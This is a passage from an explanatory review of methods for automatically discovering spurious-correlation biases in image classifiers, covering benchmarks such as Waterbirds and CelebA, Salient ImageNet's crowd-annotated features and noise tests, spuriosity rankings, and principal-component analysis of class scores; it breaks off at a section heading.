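# Automatic discovery of the biases an image classifier has learned

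## What a learned bias is and what it takes to find one

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "duck" or "fire truck". Its developers train it on a large collection of labelled pictures instead of writing recognition rules. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the program's labels mostly match those in the collection. The program can come to rely on any regularity in the pictures that helps it match the labels, including one that has nothing to do with the object. People photograph cows mostly in pastures and camels mostly in deserts, so a classifier trained on ordinary photographs tends to label a cow on sand as a camel. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) describe this textbook case and a more worrying one from 2018, in which a model for detecting pneumonia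 in chest X-rays had come to rely on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, at a slightly different spot in each hospital.

A learned bias is a trained model's dependence on a cue of this kind. Automatic discovery means searching for these biases without a list of cues to check, because a developer who thinks to check for sand may well not think to check for a metal token.

### From pixels to class scores

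An image enters the classifier as a grid of numbers, usually three for every pixel. The network is a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer before. The last set of activations before the class scores is the feature vector. In ResNet-50, which many of the studies use, this vector has 2,048 entries. Each entry is a neural feature, a number that tends to rise when some visual pattern is present.

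To score class *i*, the network multiplies each neural feature $r_j$ by a weight $w_{ij}$ and adds up the products:

$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j$$

An image classifier scores each class by taking a weighted sum of its neural features (most networks also add a constant for each class). The class with the highest score becomes the label. Suppose one neural feature responds to rippled water, has the value 2 on a picture of a lake, and carries a weight of 1.5 for "duck". It then adds 3 to the duck score whether or not there is a duck on the lake. A feature that responds to a duck's bill would enter the sum in the same way.

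*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) both describe the classifier as two functions, one that turns the image into activations and one that turns the activations into scores. With this split, researchers can search for a bias in the images and predicted labels, in the activations, or in the weights.

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, makes the average error over the training images as small as possible, and rare images have little effect on that average. Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set, while developers have only limited control over which one training produces.

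### Core and spurious features

The terms "core feature" and "spurious feature" come from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021). A core feature is a visual feature that is always part of the object a class names, such as a bird's head. A spurious feature, such as water around a duck or fingers around a sticking plaster, often appears with the object but is not part of it. Vitry and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "intrinsic" and "bias" attributes.

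Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) draw the line between core and spurious features differently in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. They count background, texture and secondary objects as non-essential, and call them spurious because their link with the label tends to change when real-world data shift. By that test a leopard's spots could be spurious, even though they are part of the leopard. Asking whether a feature is part of the labelled object is easier to do from a picture, and so suits discovery work, but the answer depends on the list of labels. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish. Bell and Wang show a typical tench photograph, in which an angler holds up the catch. ImageNet has no class "person" or "angler", so everything but the fish counts as spurious. If the photograph were labelled "angler" instead,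 the angler would be a core feature.

### Three claims inside one finding

A paper that reports a discovered bias may be claiming that a cue correlates with the class in the data, that the model's output depends on the cue, or that this dependence is unwanted. Papers often make all three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The correlation between a cue and a class can be measured by counting images. If 95% of the waterbirds in a dataset are over water and only 5% of the landbirds are, a water background correlates with the class. Someone, or some other model, has to identify which images contain the cue, but the count does not require the classifier, so it cannot show what the classifier learned. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) give the example of a set of coloured digits in which colour may predict the digit almost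 perfectly, but a model that receives the images in greyscale cannot use it. They also built a dataset of animals and plants in which the region of origin, Asia or Europe, correlates with the class. A simple classifier on top of a pretrained network could not tell the regions apart better than chance, so the correlation was of no practical use to a model.

Testing whether a classifier depends on a cue requires an experiment that changes the cue, leaves the rest of the image alone, and checks whether the output changes. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) measures this dependence with a spurious score. The test takes images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it, adds the cue, and measures how often the prediction changes to that class. The paper counts a model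 as dependent on the cue if it scores above 0.85, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every cue and class.

Such experiments rarely change only the feature being tested. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. Their ImageNet classifier recognised the bird in 100% of the plain pictures. It recognised the bird in only 5.3% of the pictures with firemen and labelled 93.4% of them "fire truck", although they showed no truck. Adding firemen also changes the size and position of the bird, and clutter alone could reduce accuracy somewhat. But clutter would spread the errors over many classes, and nearly all the errors here were in the one class associated with firemen.

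Two weaker kinds of evidence are common. One is a comparison of accuracy between images with and without the cue, but the two groups of images may also differ in other ways. The other is a heatmap, a picture that highlights the pixels that a formula rates as most influential on the output. The pneumonia finding came from heatmaps, which Adebayo and colleagues found can highlight a cue the model does not rely on.

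Whether a dependence is unwanted is a judgement that no measurement of the model can settle. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 used a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (126 papers), because it was irrelevant to the task (104), because it could do harm (80), or because a human would not use it (53), and some papers gave several reasons. These reasons can conflict. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, yet a model that predicts tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. Similarly, water behind a bird is useful evidence in a birdwatcher's phone app but a liability in a system that has to recognise birds anywhere. Judging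 a dependence unwanted therefore requires a statement of what the classifier is for and where people will use it, as well as someone who knows the field. Adebayo and colleagues make a similar point about the hospital tags in their own work, saying that it takes domain expertise to decide that a signal is spurious.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++

Most studies test their methods on datasets in which each image is labelled with both its class and a suspect cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each class is on the matching background, which leaves 56 waterbirds on land. In the test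 images, half of each class is on water and half on land. Because the researchers assigned the backgrounds, a gap in accuracy between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land is close to experimental evidence that the classifier depends on the background.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, offers no such control. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues popularised, the task is to say whether a person is blond, and the cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Nobody arranged this correlation. Blond men may also differ from blond women in hair length and make-up, so a low score on blond men does not show whether the model uses gender, hair length or make-up.

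NICO++ (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) is larger and more varied. It covers 80 categories of animals, plants, vehicles and other objects, each in 10 contexts shared by all categories, such as on grass or in water, and 10 specific to that category. Its roughly 232,400 photographs were chosen from over a million downloads, and two annotators approved each one. Every image has a label for the object and another for the context, so researchers can choose how closely the two go together in a training set.

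Researchers usually evaluate models on such data by worst-group accuracy. They divide the test images into groups, one for every combination of class and cue (four in Waterbirds), compute the accuracy on each, and report the lowest. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues' model reached 97.3% on average on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. Later work found similar worst-group accuracies for plain models on CelebA, with Zheng and colleagues reporting 45.6% and Vitry and colleagues 43.4%. Zheng and colleagues raised their figure to 83.4% by retraining the last layer against shortcuts they had extracted from the model, without using any labels for the cue.

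The worst-group accuracy of plain models on Waterbirds varies widely. Sagawa and colleagues obtained 60.0% with standard settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% when they stopped training after one pass through the data, while average accuracy stayed above 93%. The training images, and therefore the correlation, were the same each time, so the dataset alone does not determine how strong the learned bias will be. A discovery method therefore has to recover the bias from a particular trained model.

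A method that reports no context bias in a NICO++ classifier may be right, because the makers' labels show what correlates in the data and are only a rough guide to what a given model uses. Bell and colleagues measured how much of a benchmark's difficulty is due to its spurious correlation. They trained one model normally and another with extra weight on rare groups, then compared the probabilities the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst group, taking the logarithm of the reweighted model's probability divided by the normal model's. A high value means that the task is hard because of the correlation. CelebA scored 2.39 and Waterbirds 1.32, but NICO++ scored −0.47. In published results, the best correction method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++.

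### Why missing counterexamples hide a bias

A classifier that uses only the background, labeling every bird over water a waterbird, can still score well on waterbirds. If a test set has 1,000 of them in the same proportions as the training data, with 950 over water and 50 over land, the classifier gets the 950 right and the 50 wrong, so it scores 95%. A classifier that uses only the bird and gets one waterbird in twenty wrong, regardless of background, also scores 95%.

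| Waterbirds in the test set | Uses only the background | Uses only the bird |
|---|---|---|
| 95% over water, 5% over land | 95% | 95% |
| All over land | 0% | 95% |
| Half over water, half over land (as in the official test set) | 50% | 95% |
| All over water | 100% | 95% |

The two classifiers are indistinguishable on ordinary test images. Without the 50 exceptions, the biased classifier scores higher. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal the bias either, because the group that would reveal it is empty and drops out of the calculation.

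Many discovery methods look for what misclassified images have in common. They depend on counterexamples, which are images that break the usual pairing, such as a waterbird on land. If every test image follows the pattern, the bias produces no mistakes to examine. Singla and Feizi raised this objection to earlier error-based work, pointing out that a model can be right about every image because of a spurious feature. Păduraru and colleagues add that benchmarks like Waterbirds supply counterexamples by design, whereas ordinary datasets rarely supply them. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. If one image in twenty breaks a given pairing, a class will contain two or three exceptions on average. If one in a hundred does, a random set of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none.

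When the images needed to expose a bias are missing, researchers can either make them, by editing existing images or generating new ones, or search the classifier's activations and weights, which contain traces of a dependence even if it has never caused an error.

### CLIP and captioning models

Many discovery methods use other models to identify what is in an image, which avoids paying people to label it. The most widely used is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and one for texts, and both produce vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of pairs and adjusts the networks so that the vectors of true pairs point in more similar directions and those of all the mismatched pairs move apart.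 After training, the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well a text fits an image, so a researcher can rank photographs by their similarity to the word "bamboo" even if nobody has labelled them for bamboo. Other methods use a captioning model, which writes a description of the image. *ClipCap* (2021) converts the CLIP vector of an image into a short sequence of vectors of the kind that the language model GPT-2 uses for words. GPT-2 then continues the sequence with a caption, one word or word fragment at a time. Methods that rely on these models are unlikely to find a cue that captions seldom mention, such as a slight blur in the background.

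### From lists of suspects to automatic search

Before these tools, according to Singla and Feizi, people guessed which spurious features a classifier might use, paid annotators to label them, and sometimes assembled new pictures, such as cows on beaches, to test their guesses. Labelling a dataset the size of ImageNet was expensive, and people could only test for features they had already thought of.

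Heatmaps can expose a bias without a list of possible biases to check, but someone still has to look at them and recognise the problem. In a well-known demonstration from 2016, they showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow around them. Adebayo and colleagues tested the ability of 200 participants to notice such cues. When participants had not been told which cue to expect, none of the explanation methods in the study helped them notice that the model relied on one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way of measuring the same ability and reached more positive conclusions about some explanation methods.

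Later work automates more of the inspection. Salient ImageNet uses a network's features as detectors, and people only judge whether each feature shows the object or its surroundings. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, objected that many earlier methods either left people to interpret the images or could only choose words from a preset vocabulary. Their system, Bias-to-Text, instead draws keywords from automatic captions of the misclassified images.

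## Salient ImageNet: asking people about a network's internal features

Salient ImageNet grew out of an earlier system, Barlow, which Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) described in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. Barlow looks for visual patterns that go with a classifier's mistakes. It describes each image by the 2,048 neural features of a separate network, keeps the 20 that are most informative about whether the classifier will err on a given class, and fits a small decision tree to them. For example, a standard ResNet-50 mislabelled 30.9% of the purses in ImageNet's training set. Among purse images where a feature that responds to buckles was weak, it mislabelled 41.8%, and those images accounted for 64% of all the purse errors. A buckle is part of a purse, so this is a core feature that the classifier seems to overuse. Barlow also found spurious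 features, such as dog collars for the class "Rhodesian ridgeback". When the classifier predicted this dog breed, it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall and 31.8% of the time if the collar feature was weak.

Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft tried Barlow, and one remarked that a feature tied to seat belts "looks like a hair detector". But Barlow relies on the classifier's mistakes, so it misses any bias that causes none. Singla and Feizi therefore stopped using failures to select features and looked for those that raise a class score, whether or not the resulting label is correct.

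### Features from an adversarially trained network

A neural feature is only useful here if a person can tell what it responds to. In an ordinary network that is difficult. One can alter an image step by step so that a chosen feature rises, but the alterations tend to be invisible noise. Networks that have gone through adversarial training behave differently. In this kind of training, an inner step first searches for the small change to each image that hurts the network most, and the network then learns from the changed image:

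$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \rho} \ell\big(h_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the network, $\ell$ is its error on the correct label $y$, and $\rho$ is the largest change allowed, measured as the length of the vector of all pixel changes. Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 trained with $\rho = 3$. If spread evenly over a standard input image, a change of this size shifts each pixel value by about two steps on a 255-step brightness scale. When an image is altered to activate a feature more strongly in a network trained this way, recognisable things appear, such as more wire or foliage.

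Adversarial training reduces accuracy, so most deployed classifiers are trained without it. Singla and Feizi used the robust network only to obtain features, then used those features to test ordinary networks.

### The importance score

Nobody can inspect 2,048 features for each of 1,000 classes. To shorten the list for class *i*, Singla and Feizi collected the training images that the robust network assigns to that class, averaged each neural feature over them, and multiplied the average by the feature's weight in the last layer:

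$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\; w_{ij}$$

This is the average number of points that feature *j* adds to the score of class *i*. Take three invented features for "drake", a male duck:

| Neural feature | Mean activation | Weight for "drake" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rippled water | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| Green head | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Grass | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

Water ranks first because it contributes most, although grass is the most active and the green head has the largest weight. Singla and Feizi kept the top five features of each class.

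The score misses features that matter a great deal in only a few images, because their mean is low. It is also computed for one class at a time, so a feature that raised all 1,000 class scores equally would rank high for every class without ever changing a label. The cutoff of five features per class is arbitrary too. At least 19 spurious features turned up at each rank, with more at ranks four and five than at higher ranks. Singla and Feizi concluded that a thorough search might have to go further down the list.

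### What the crowd workers saw

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw three displays for each feature. The first showed the five images that activated the feature most, chosen from those the robust network assigned to the class.

Five pictures of seabirds may all show sky, water and ground, so the second display marked the region where the feature was active. Just before its last step, a ResNet-50 has a coarse grid of numbers for each neural feature, with one number per region of the image. The neural feature is the average of these numbers. Singla and Feizi rescaled the grid to run from 0 to 1, enlarged it to the size of the image, and called the result a neural activation map. It is laid over the photograph as a heatmap to show where the feature is active, whereas the heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues tested show which pixels influence the output.

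The third display, the feature attack, was for cases where the heatmap covered two things. It changes the photograph in 25 steps, each in the direction that increases the feature's activation fastest. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the attack amplified the wires. Workers seem to have made little use of the attack. Their written reasons contain "highlighted", the form's word for heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified" 29 times. However, the instructions told them to use the attack only when the heatmap was unclear.

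Each worker also saw a description of the class beside these displays, with a definition, Wikipedia links and three sample photographs. The worker had to decide whether the feature's focus was part of the main object, a separate object, or the background. Five workers judged each feature. If at least three chose "separate object" or "background", Singla and Feizi counted the feature as spurious for that class. Otherwise, they counted it as core.

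The wording of the question affected the workers' answers. In a first trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could disappear without changing the label, and workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. The final version asked instead whether the attribute is part of the object. The paper's first version, *Causal ImageNet* (2021), used the term "causal" for attributes that the published version calls "core". The new term better fits the workers' task, since they did not judge causes.

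The study covered five features for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 features in total. Most of the classes were ones on which two networks did best or worst. Workers judged 160 of the features spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five features were spurious.

A majority vote hides how close some decisions were. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) reproduce the votes on one feature of the Alpine ibex, a mountain goat. Two workers saw the animal's leg and head in the red region, and three saw the mountain. The dataset labels the feature spurious, just as it would have if the vote had been unanimous.

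### From five images to sixty-five

The method saves labour only if a feature that highlights water in its five strongest images also highlights water in many others. For each feature and class, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images in the class that activated the feature most, about 5% of the class's roughly 1,300 training images. They showed workers the top five and bottom five of the 65, with heatmaps, and asked whether the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers said they did.

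Collecting these images for all 1,160 features gave 52,521 different photographs, about 226 per class. Each photograph has one or more activation maps that serve as soft masks, which give every pixel a value between 0 and 1 instead of a hard outline. Nobody drew these masks by hand, and they often cover only part of the thing they mark.

### Noise in core and spurious regions

Up to this point the procedure has described the robust network. To test another classifier, Singla and Feizi disturbed the marked regions and measured how much accuracy fell. They decided against painting regions black, because classifiers never meet black patches in training and might fail for that reason alone. Instead they added random noise in proportion to the mask:

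$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $m$ is the mask, $z$ is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Most tests used $\sigma = 0.25$, which leaves the content visible to a person.

Core accuracy is a classifier's accuracy when noise is added to the spurious regions, so that it has to rely on the core ones. Spurious accuracy is its accuracy when noise is added to the core regions. If an image has several masks of one kind, the largest mask value at each pixel determines the noise level there. A classifier that recognises objects by their own parts should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

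In the paper's most striking case, a standard ResNet-50 labelled 95.4% of drakes correctly, but noise on either of the class's two spurious features, one of which was water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points. Noise on any of the three core features, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points, or three of 65 images. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is lenient because a class can meet it by comparing its most damaging spurious feature with its least important core feature.

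Singla and Feizi also compared four standard models, two ResNets and two EfficientNets, which are a newer design. All four lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions, at every noise strength. Singla and Feizi conclude that trained models do not distinguish between core and spurious regions.

### Does the noise test measure reliance?

At $\sigma = 0.25$ the water behind the drake is still visible, which is why Singla and Feizi chose that strength. The test therefore shows that the classifier's answer changes easily when the water becomes grainy, but not what happens when the water is removed. Reliance on water would explain this result, but the grain itself could also cause it by resembling the texture of some other class. A given amount of noise may also degrade smooth water more than a boldly patterned head.

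Another problem is that masks differ in size, so a large background mask lets in more noise than a small mask over a beak. To control for this, Singla and Feizi took 15 of the 34 classes and raised $\sigma$ for the core feature until the total noise, measured as the length of the noise vector, was about as large as for the spurious feature. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for six of the classes.

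| Class | Spurious region, σ = 0.25 | Core region, σ = 0.25 | Core region, total noise matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 46.2 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Wok | 46.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Ostrich | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Bulbul | 27.7 | 4.6 | 29.2 |
| Coucal | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |

The paper reports "similar trends" after the control. That holds for 11 of the 15 classes, including the drake. For the bulbul, the two drops become about equal, and for the coucal, the house finch and the jacamar, the order reverses. The control may overcorrect, since it puts stronger noise into a smaller area. Still, some of the 34 classes are probably on the list because of the size of the masks.

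The comparison of the four models had another weakness, which Singla himself helped to point out. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) note that the original core and spurious accuracies came from different sets of images, because few images have both kinds of mask. The masks also overlapped, so noise meant for the background often fell on the object. Their revised test uses the same images for both measures. It enlarges the core mask by up to 30 pixels on every side and treats everything outside it as spurious. They also adapted a score from Moayeri (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, to allow for the fact that some models tolerate noise of any kind better than others. Relative core sensitivity divides the gap between core and spurious accuracy by the largest gap possible at the same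 average:

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{acc^{(C)} - acc^{(S)}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \tfrac12\big(acc^{(C)} + acc^{(S)}\big)$$

A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way had a core accuracy of 52.0% and a spurious accuracy of 12.1%. Their average is 32.1%, which allows a gap of at most 64.1 points. The actual gap was 39.9 points, so the score is 0.62. Noise on the object hurt this model far more than noise around it. Across 42 pretrained models, the average score was 0.41 for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, and 0.23 for vision transformers, which process it as a sequence of patches. Both averages are above zero under the better measurement, which contradicts the earlier claim that models do not distinguish core from spurious regions. However, the enlarged core mask admits more noise, and the revised test does not control for area.

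### Auditing one network with another's features

The features come from the robust network, but the model being tested for reliance on them is a different network. Singla, Nushi and colleagues had already acknowledged in the Barlow paper that, in such a case, the features are attributes of the data and not necessarily part of the tested model's own representation. The list of features can therefore include cues that the tested model doesn't use, though the noise test can catch these, at least in principle. It also omits any cue that the tested model uses but the robust network doesn't.

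Wang and colleagues give the fullest reply, arguing that the data determine which patterns predict a class, so nearly all models will find the strongest ones. They report that 89 models tended to be biased on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. In a separate test, they removed colour, texture or shape from the regions of all 5,000 features they had by then, and the resulting losses in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer correlated at 0.72. They add that adversarially trained networks rely more on spurious features than others do, so a list made from such a network should err towards including too many. In 2022, *Spurious Features Everywhere*, by another group, used principal components instead of single neural features and also found that spurious features from a robust model transfer to other ImageNet classifiers.

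This is good evidence that the listed cues matter to many models. It provides little information about cues missing from the list, because the 89 models were compared only on features the robust network supplied. Wang and colleagues accept that the method finds only a subset of spurious features, partly for this reason and partly because they looked at only five features per class.

### Cues that occupy no region

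Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which heatmaps and feature attacks cannot display. If a feature responds to gender in a portrait, its heatmap will probably highlight the face. A worker asked whether the red region is part of the person will say yes, and the feature will enter the dataset as core. The noise test cannot detect this mistake either, because gender has no separate region to which noise could be added. The same should hold for lighting, blur, or camera angle.

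Wang and colleagues made some progress by also showing the images on which a feature is *least* active. They kept the robust network fixed and trained only a new last layer to tell blond from brown hair in CelebA. One feature focused on faces instead of hair, and the people in its highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images appeared to differ in race. The known bias in CelebA concerns gender, and they believe they were the first to report a racial one. Their evidence is a visual comparison of a few portraits, and they did not measure how the classifier performs on blond people with brown skin.

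On Waterbirds, a dataset whose makers labeled its bias, the same shortcut found features that focused entirely on the background, and the lowest-ranked waterbird images showed land. The shortcut thus recovered the known bias, although a background that fills most of the picture is about the easiest kind of cue to show in a heatmap.

### All of ImageNet, and the fifteen hardest classes

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi extended the annotation to the remaining 768 classes. Of the resulting total of 5,000 pairs of class and feature, workers judged 4,370 core and 630 spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious feature. The check on the masks was also harder, because it used the top 260 images per feature instead of 65. Workers confirmed that the masks focused on the same thing across images for 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. The masks are therefore less reliable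 for spurious features, which matter most in a search for biases. The University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* website offers 6,405,835 masks, exactly five per ImageNet training image. The check did not include most of these masks, since it covered only 260 images per feature.

The masks cover enough images to be used in training. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi added noise outside the core region in randomly chosen batches and penalised the network when its error depended on pixels there. Core accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. Training and testing used the same kind of noise, so part of the gain may come from learning to ignore noise. The penalty alone, without noise, added 2.4 points. The researchers also think some spurious features are worth keeping. For example, when the glare of a flame completely hides a matchstick, the flame is the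 best evidence that the matchstick is there.

For 15 classes, all five features were spurious, so there were no core masks. In *Hard ImageNet* (2022), Moayeri, Singla and Feizi had people outline the objects by hand in 19,097 training and 750 validation images of these classes, which include ski, snorkel, hockey puck and space bar. They then used the outlines to remove the object by greying out its pixels, greying out the whole box around it to hide its shape too, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. A vision transformer choosing among all 1,000 classes still gave the original label more than half the time under each treatment.

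This is stronger evidence than the noise test provides, because the model still predicts the label after the object is removed, so the surroundings must be enough to produce it. However, the images are still unnatural, and the result concerns classes picked for having strong cues. The outlines also suggest why the model relies on the surroundings. Objects in Hard ImageNet take up less of the picture and sit further from its centre than those in a comparison set of everyday classes such as cars and birds, and the standard cropping step sometimes cuts them out entirely, which limits what a model can learn about them.

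### Sorting real photographs

Wang and colleagues, a team that included both authors of Salient ImageNet, ended up rejecting its noise test. They give three reasons. Noisy images are unlike anything a model meets in use, the results shift with the strength of the noise, and some newer models train on noisy images, so their scores are not comparable with those of others. Their replacement leaves the images alone and sorts them. The spuriosity of an image $x$ for class *c* is the average activation of the class's spurious features, each expressed in standard deviations from its mean over the class:

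$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

The ranking for "otter" has otters in water at the top and otters on land at the bottom. The "spurious gap" is the difference in accuracy between the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked of a class's 50 validation images. Averaged over the 357 classes, all 89 models were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the low-ranked images.

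The two tests give conflicting results for CLIP. In the noise test, CLIP models that label images by comparing them with class names, without training on ImageNet, had the lowest relative core sensitivity of all. On sorted photographs, the same kind of model was unusually accurate without the spurious cues, given its accuracy with them. Independent work has also found that CLIP has an advantage on unfamiliar images, so its poor result in the noise test may have more to do with noise than with spurious features. Both tests indicate that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features.

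Sorting has its own problems. Otters on land may also differ from otters in water in pose, distance and lighting. The gap is also reliable only if enough of the otters are out of water. If 45 of the 50 otters are in water, half of the "low" group is in water too, and the gap will understate the bias.

In 15.7% of the classes, models were less accurate on the images with the most spurious content than on those with the least. For car wheels, the average drop was 54.2 points, because the images with the most spurious content show whole cars and the models labelled them as cars. Wang and colleagues call this spurious feature collision. They found that 63.8% of the spurious features are core features of some other class. Many of the images are also arguably mislabelled. In the five classes with the largest drops, 80% of the high-ranked validation images contained objects from more than one class,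 compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones.

Wang and colleagues then retrained the last layer of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each class. This narrowed the average gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on misclassified images instead, as several earlier repair methods do, narrowed the gap less and lowered accuracy more, perhaps because many errors come from bad labels rather than missing cues.

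### What later studies did with the masks

Some researchers have used the workers' verdicts to check automatic methods. *Diffexplainer* (2024) uses an image generator to produce pictures that activate a neural feature, decides automatically whether the feature is core or spurious, and measures agreement with Salient ImageNet on 90 classes. For the marmot class, the pictures generated for three features showed the animal, which matches what the workers had found. Where the method and the workers disagree, either could be wrong, because some of the workers' verdicts were decided by votes of three to two.

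The noise test is also still in use. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) measures how much predictions change with noise outside the core mask relative to noise inside it, and compares the result with a new index based on the patches that a transformer processes. Agreement between the two would support the new index only to the extent that the noise test is sound. *AttributionScanner* (2024) uses the training method without human masks, adding noise to the regions that heatmaps mark in suspicious groups of images and retraining the model on the altered images. *Corner Cases* (2025) follows up the finding on small and off-centre objects with a new variant of ImageNet, and reports that backgrounds carry stronger spurious cues when the object is small or far from the centre.

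In the most recent of these studies, *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) question whether a cue has one fixed effect. They define a contextual distractor as a region that lowers the correct class's score when the rest of the image is visible. The same region may raise that score when little else is visible. On photographs from Salient ImageNet, the average contribution of such regions fell almost in a straight line as more of the rest became visible. Shapley values, a widely used way of dividing credit among parts of an image, average over all these situations and can therefore give a distractor positive credit. The study compares them with the least core, a rule from game theory under which the rest of the image must receive nearly as much credit as the score it produces alone. This leaves little or no credit for a region that lowers the full image's score.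 A spurious mask in Salient ImageNet therefore marks where a suspect cue is, but whether the cue helps or hurts has to be measured for each class and photograph.

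## Testing classifiers on images that show the cue without the object

A photograph of water with no duck in it tests whether water alone makes a classifier predict "duck". Adding noise to the water around a duck can show only that the classifier is sensitive to the water. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (ICCV 2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues built a test using images without the object for 100 ImageNet classes. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. About 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Classifiers trained on them label pictures of feeders with no hummingbirds "hummingbird".

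This kind of error hardly affects accuracy on the ImageNet test set, where every image shows an object from one of the 1,000 classes. A related kind does affect it, because classifiers label some fountains "fireboat". Jets of water appear in photographs of both, but more often in those of fireboats.

### Principal components of a class score

Singla and Feizi's ranking by average contribution can easily miss a cue such as the feeder, which appears in a minority of the photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues instead looked at how contributions vary across photographs of the class.

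For class *k*, they multiply each neural feature of an image $x$ by its weight for the class, which gives a vector $\psi_k(x)$ with entries $w_{kj}\,r_j(x)$. These entries add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis takes the vectors of all training images in the class and finds the direction in which they vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction $v_l$ is a mixture of neural features. Its contribution to the score of an image is

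$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k,\; v_l\big\rangle$$

where $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average. The second factor measures how far the image lies from the average along the direction, and the first converts that distance into points of class score. The contributions of all components, plus a constant, add up exactly to the score.

In an invented example with two neural features, an image exceeds the class average by 1 point on the first feature and 2 points on the second. The component directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). Along the first direction, the image lies 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2 units from the average. The entries of that direction add up to 1.4, so the component contributes 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 points. Along the second direction, the image lies at −1 and the entries add up to −0.2, so that component contributes (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.2 points. The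 two contributions add up to 3 points, the image's total excess over the class average.

The 1,000 classes share only 2,048 units, and several units can respond to the same thing. The components that Neural PCA finds for one class are at right angles to each other, so they tend to pick out different groups of photographs. However, Neural PCA could miss a cue that looked the same in every photograph of a class, because the cue would produce no variation. A ranking by average contribution would not miss it.

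### How two people labelled the components

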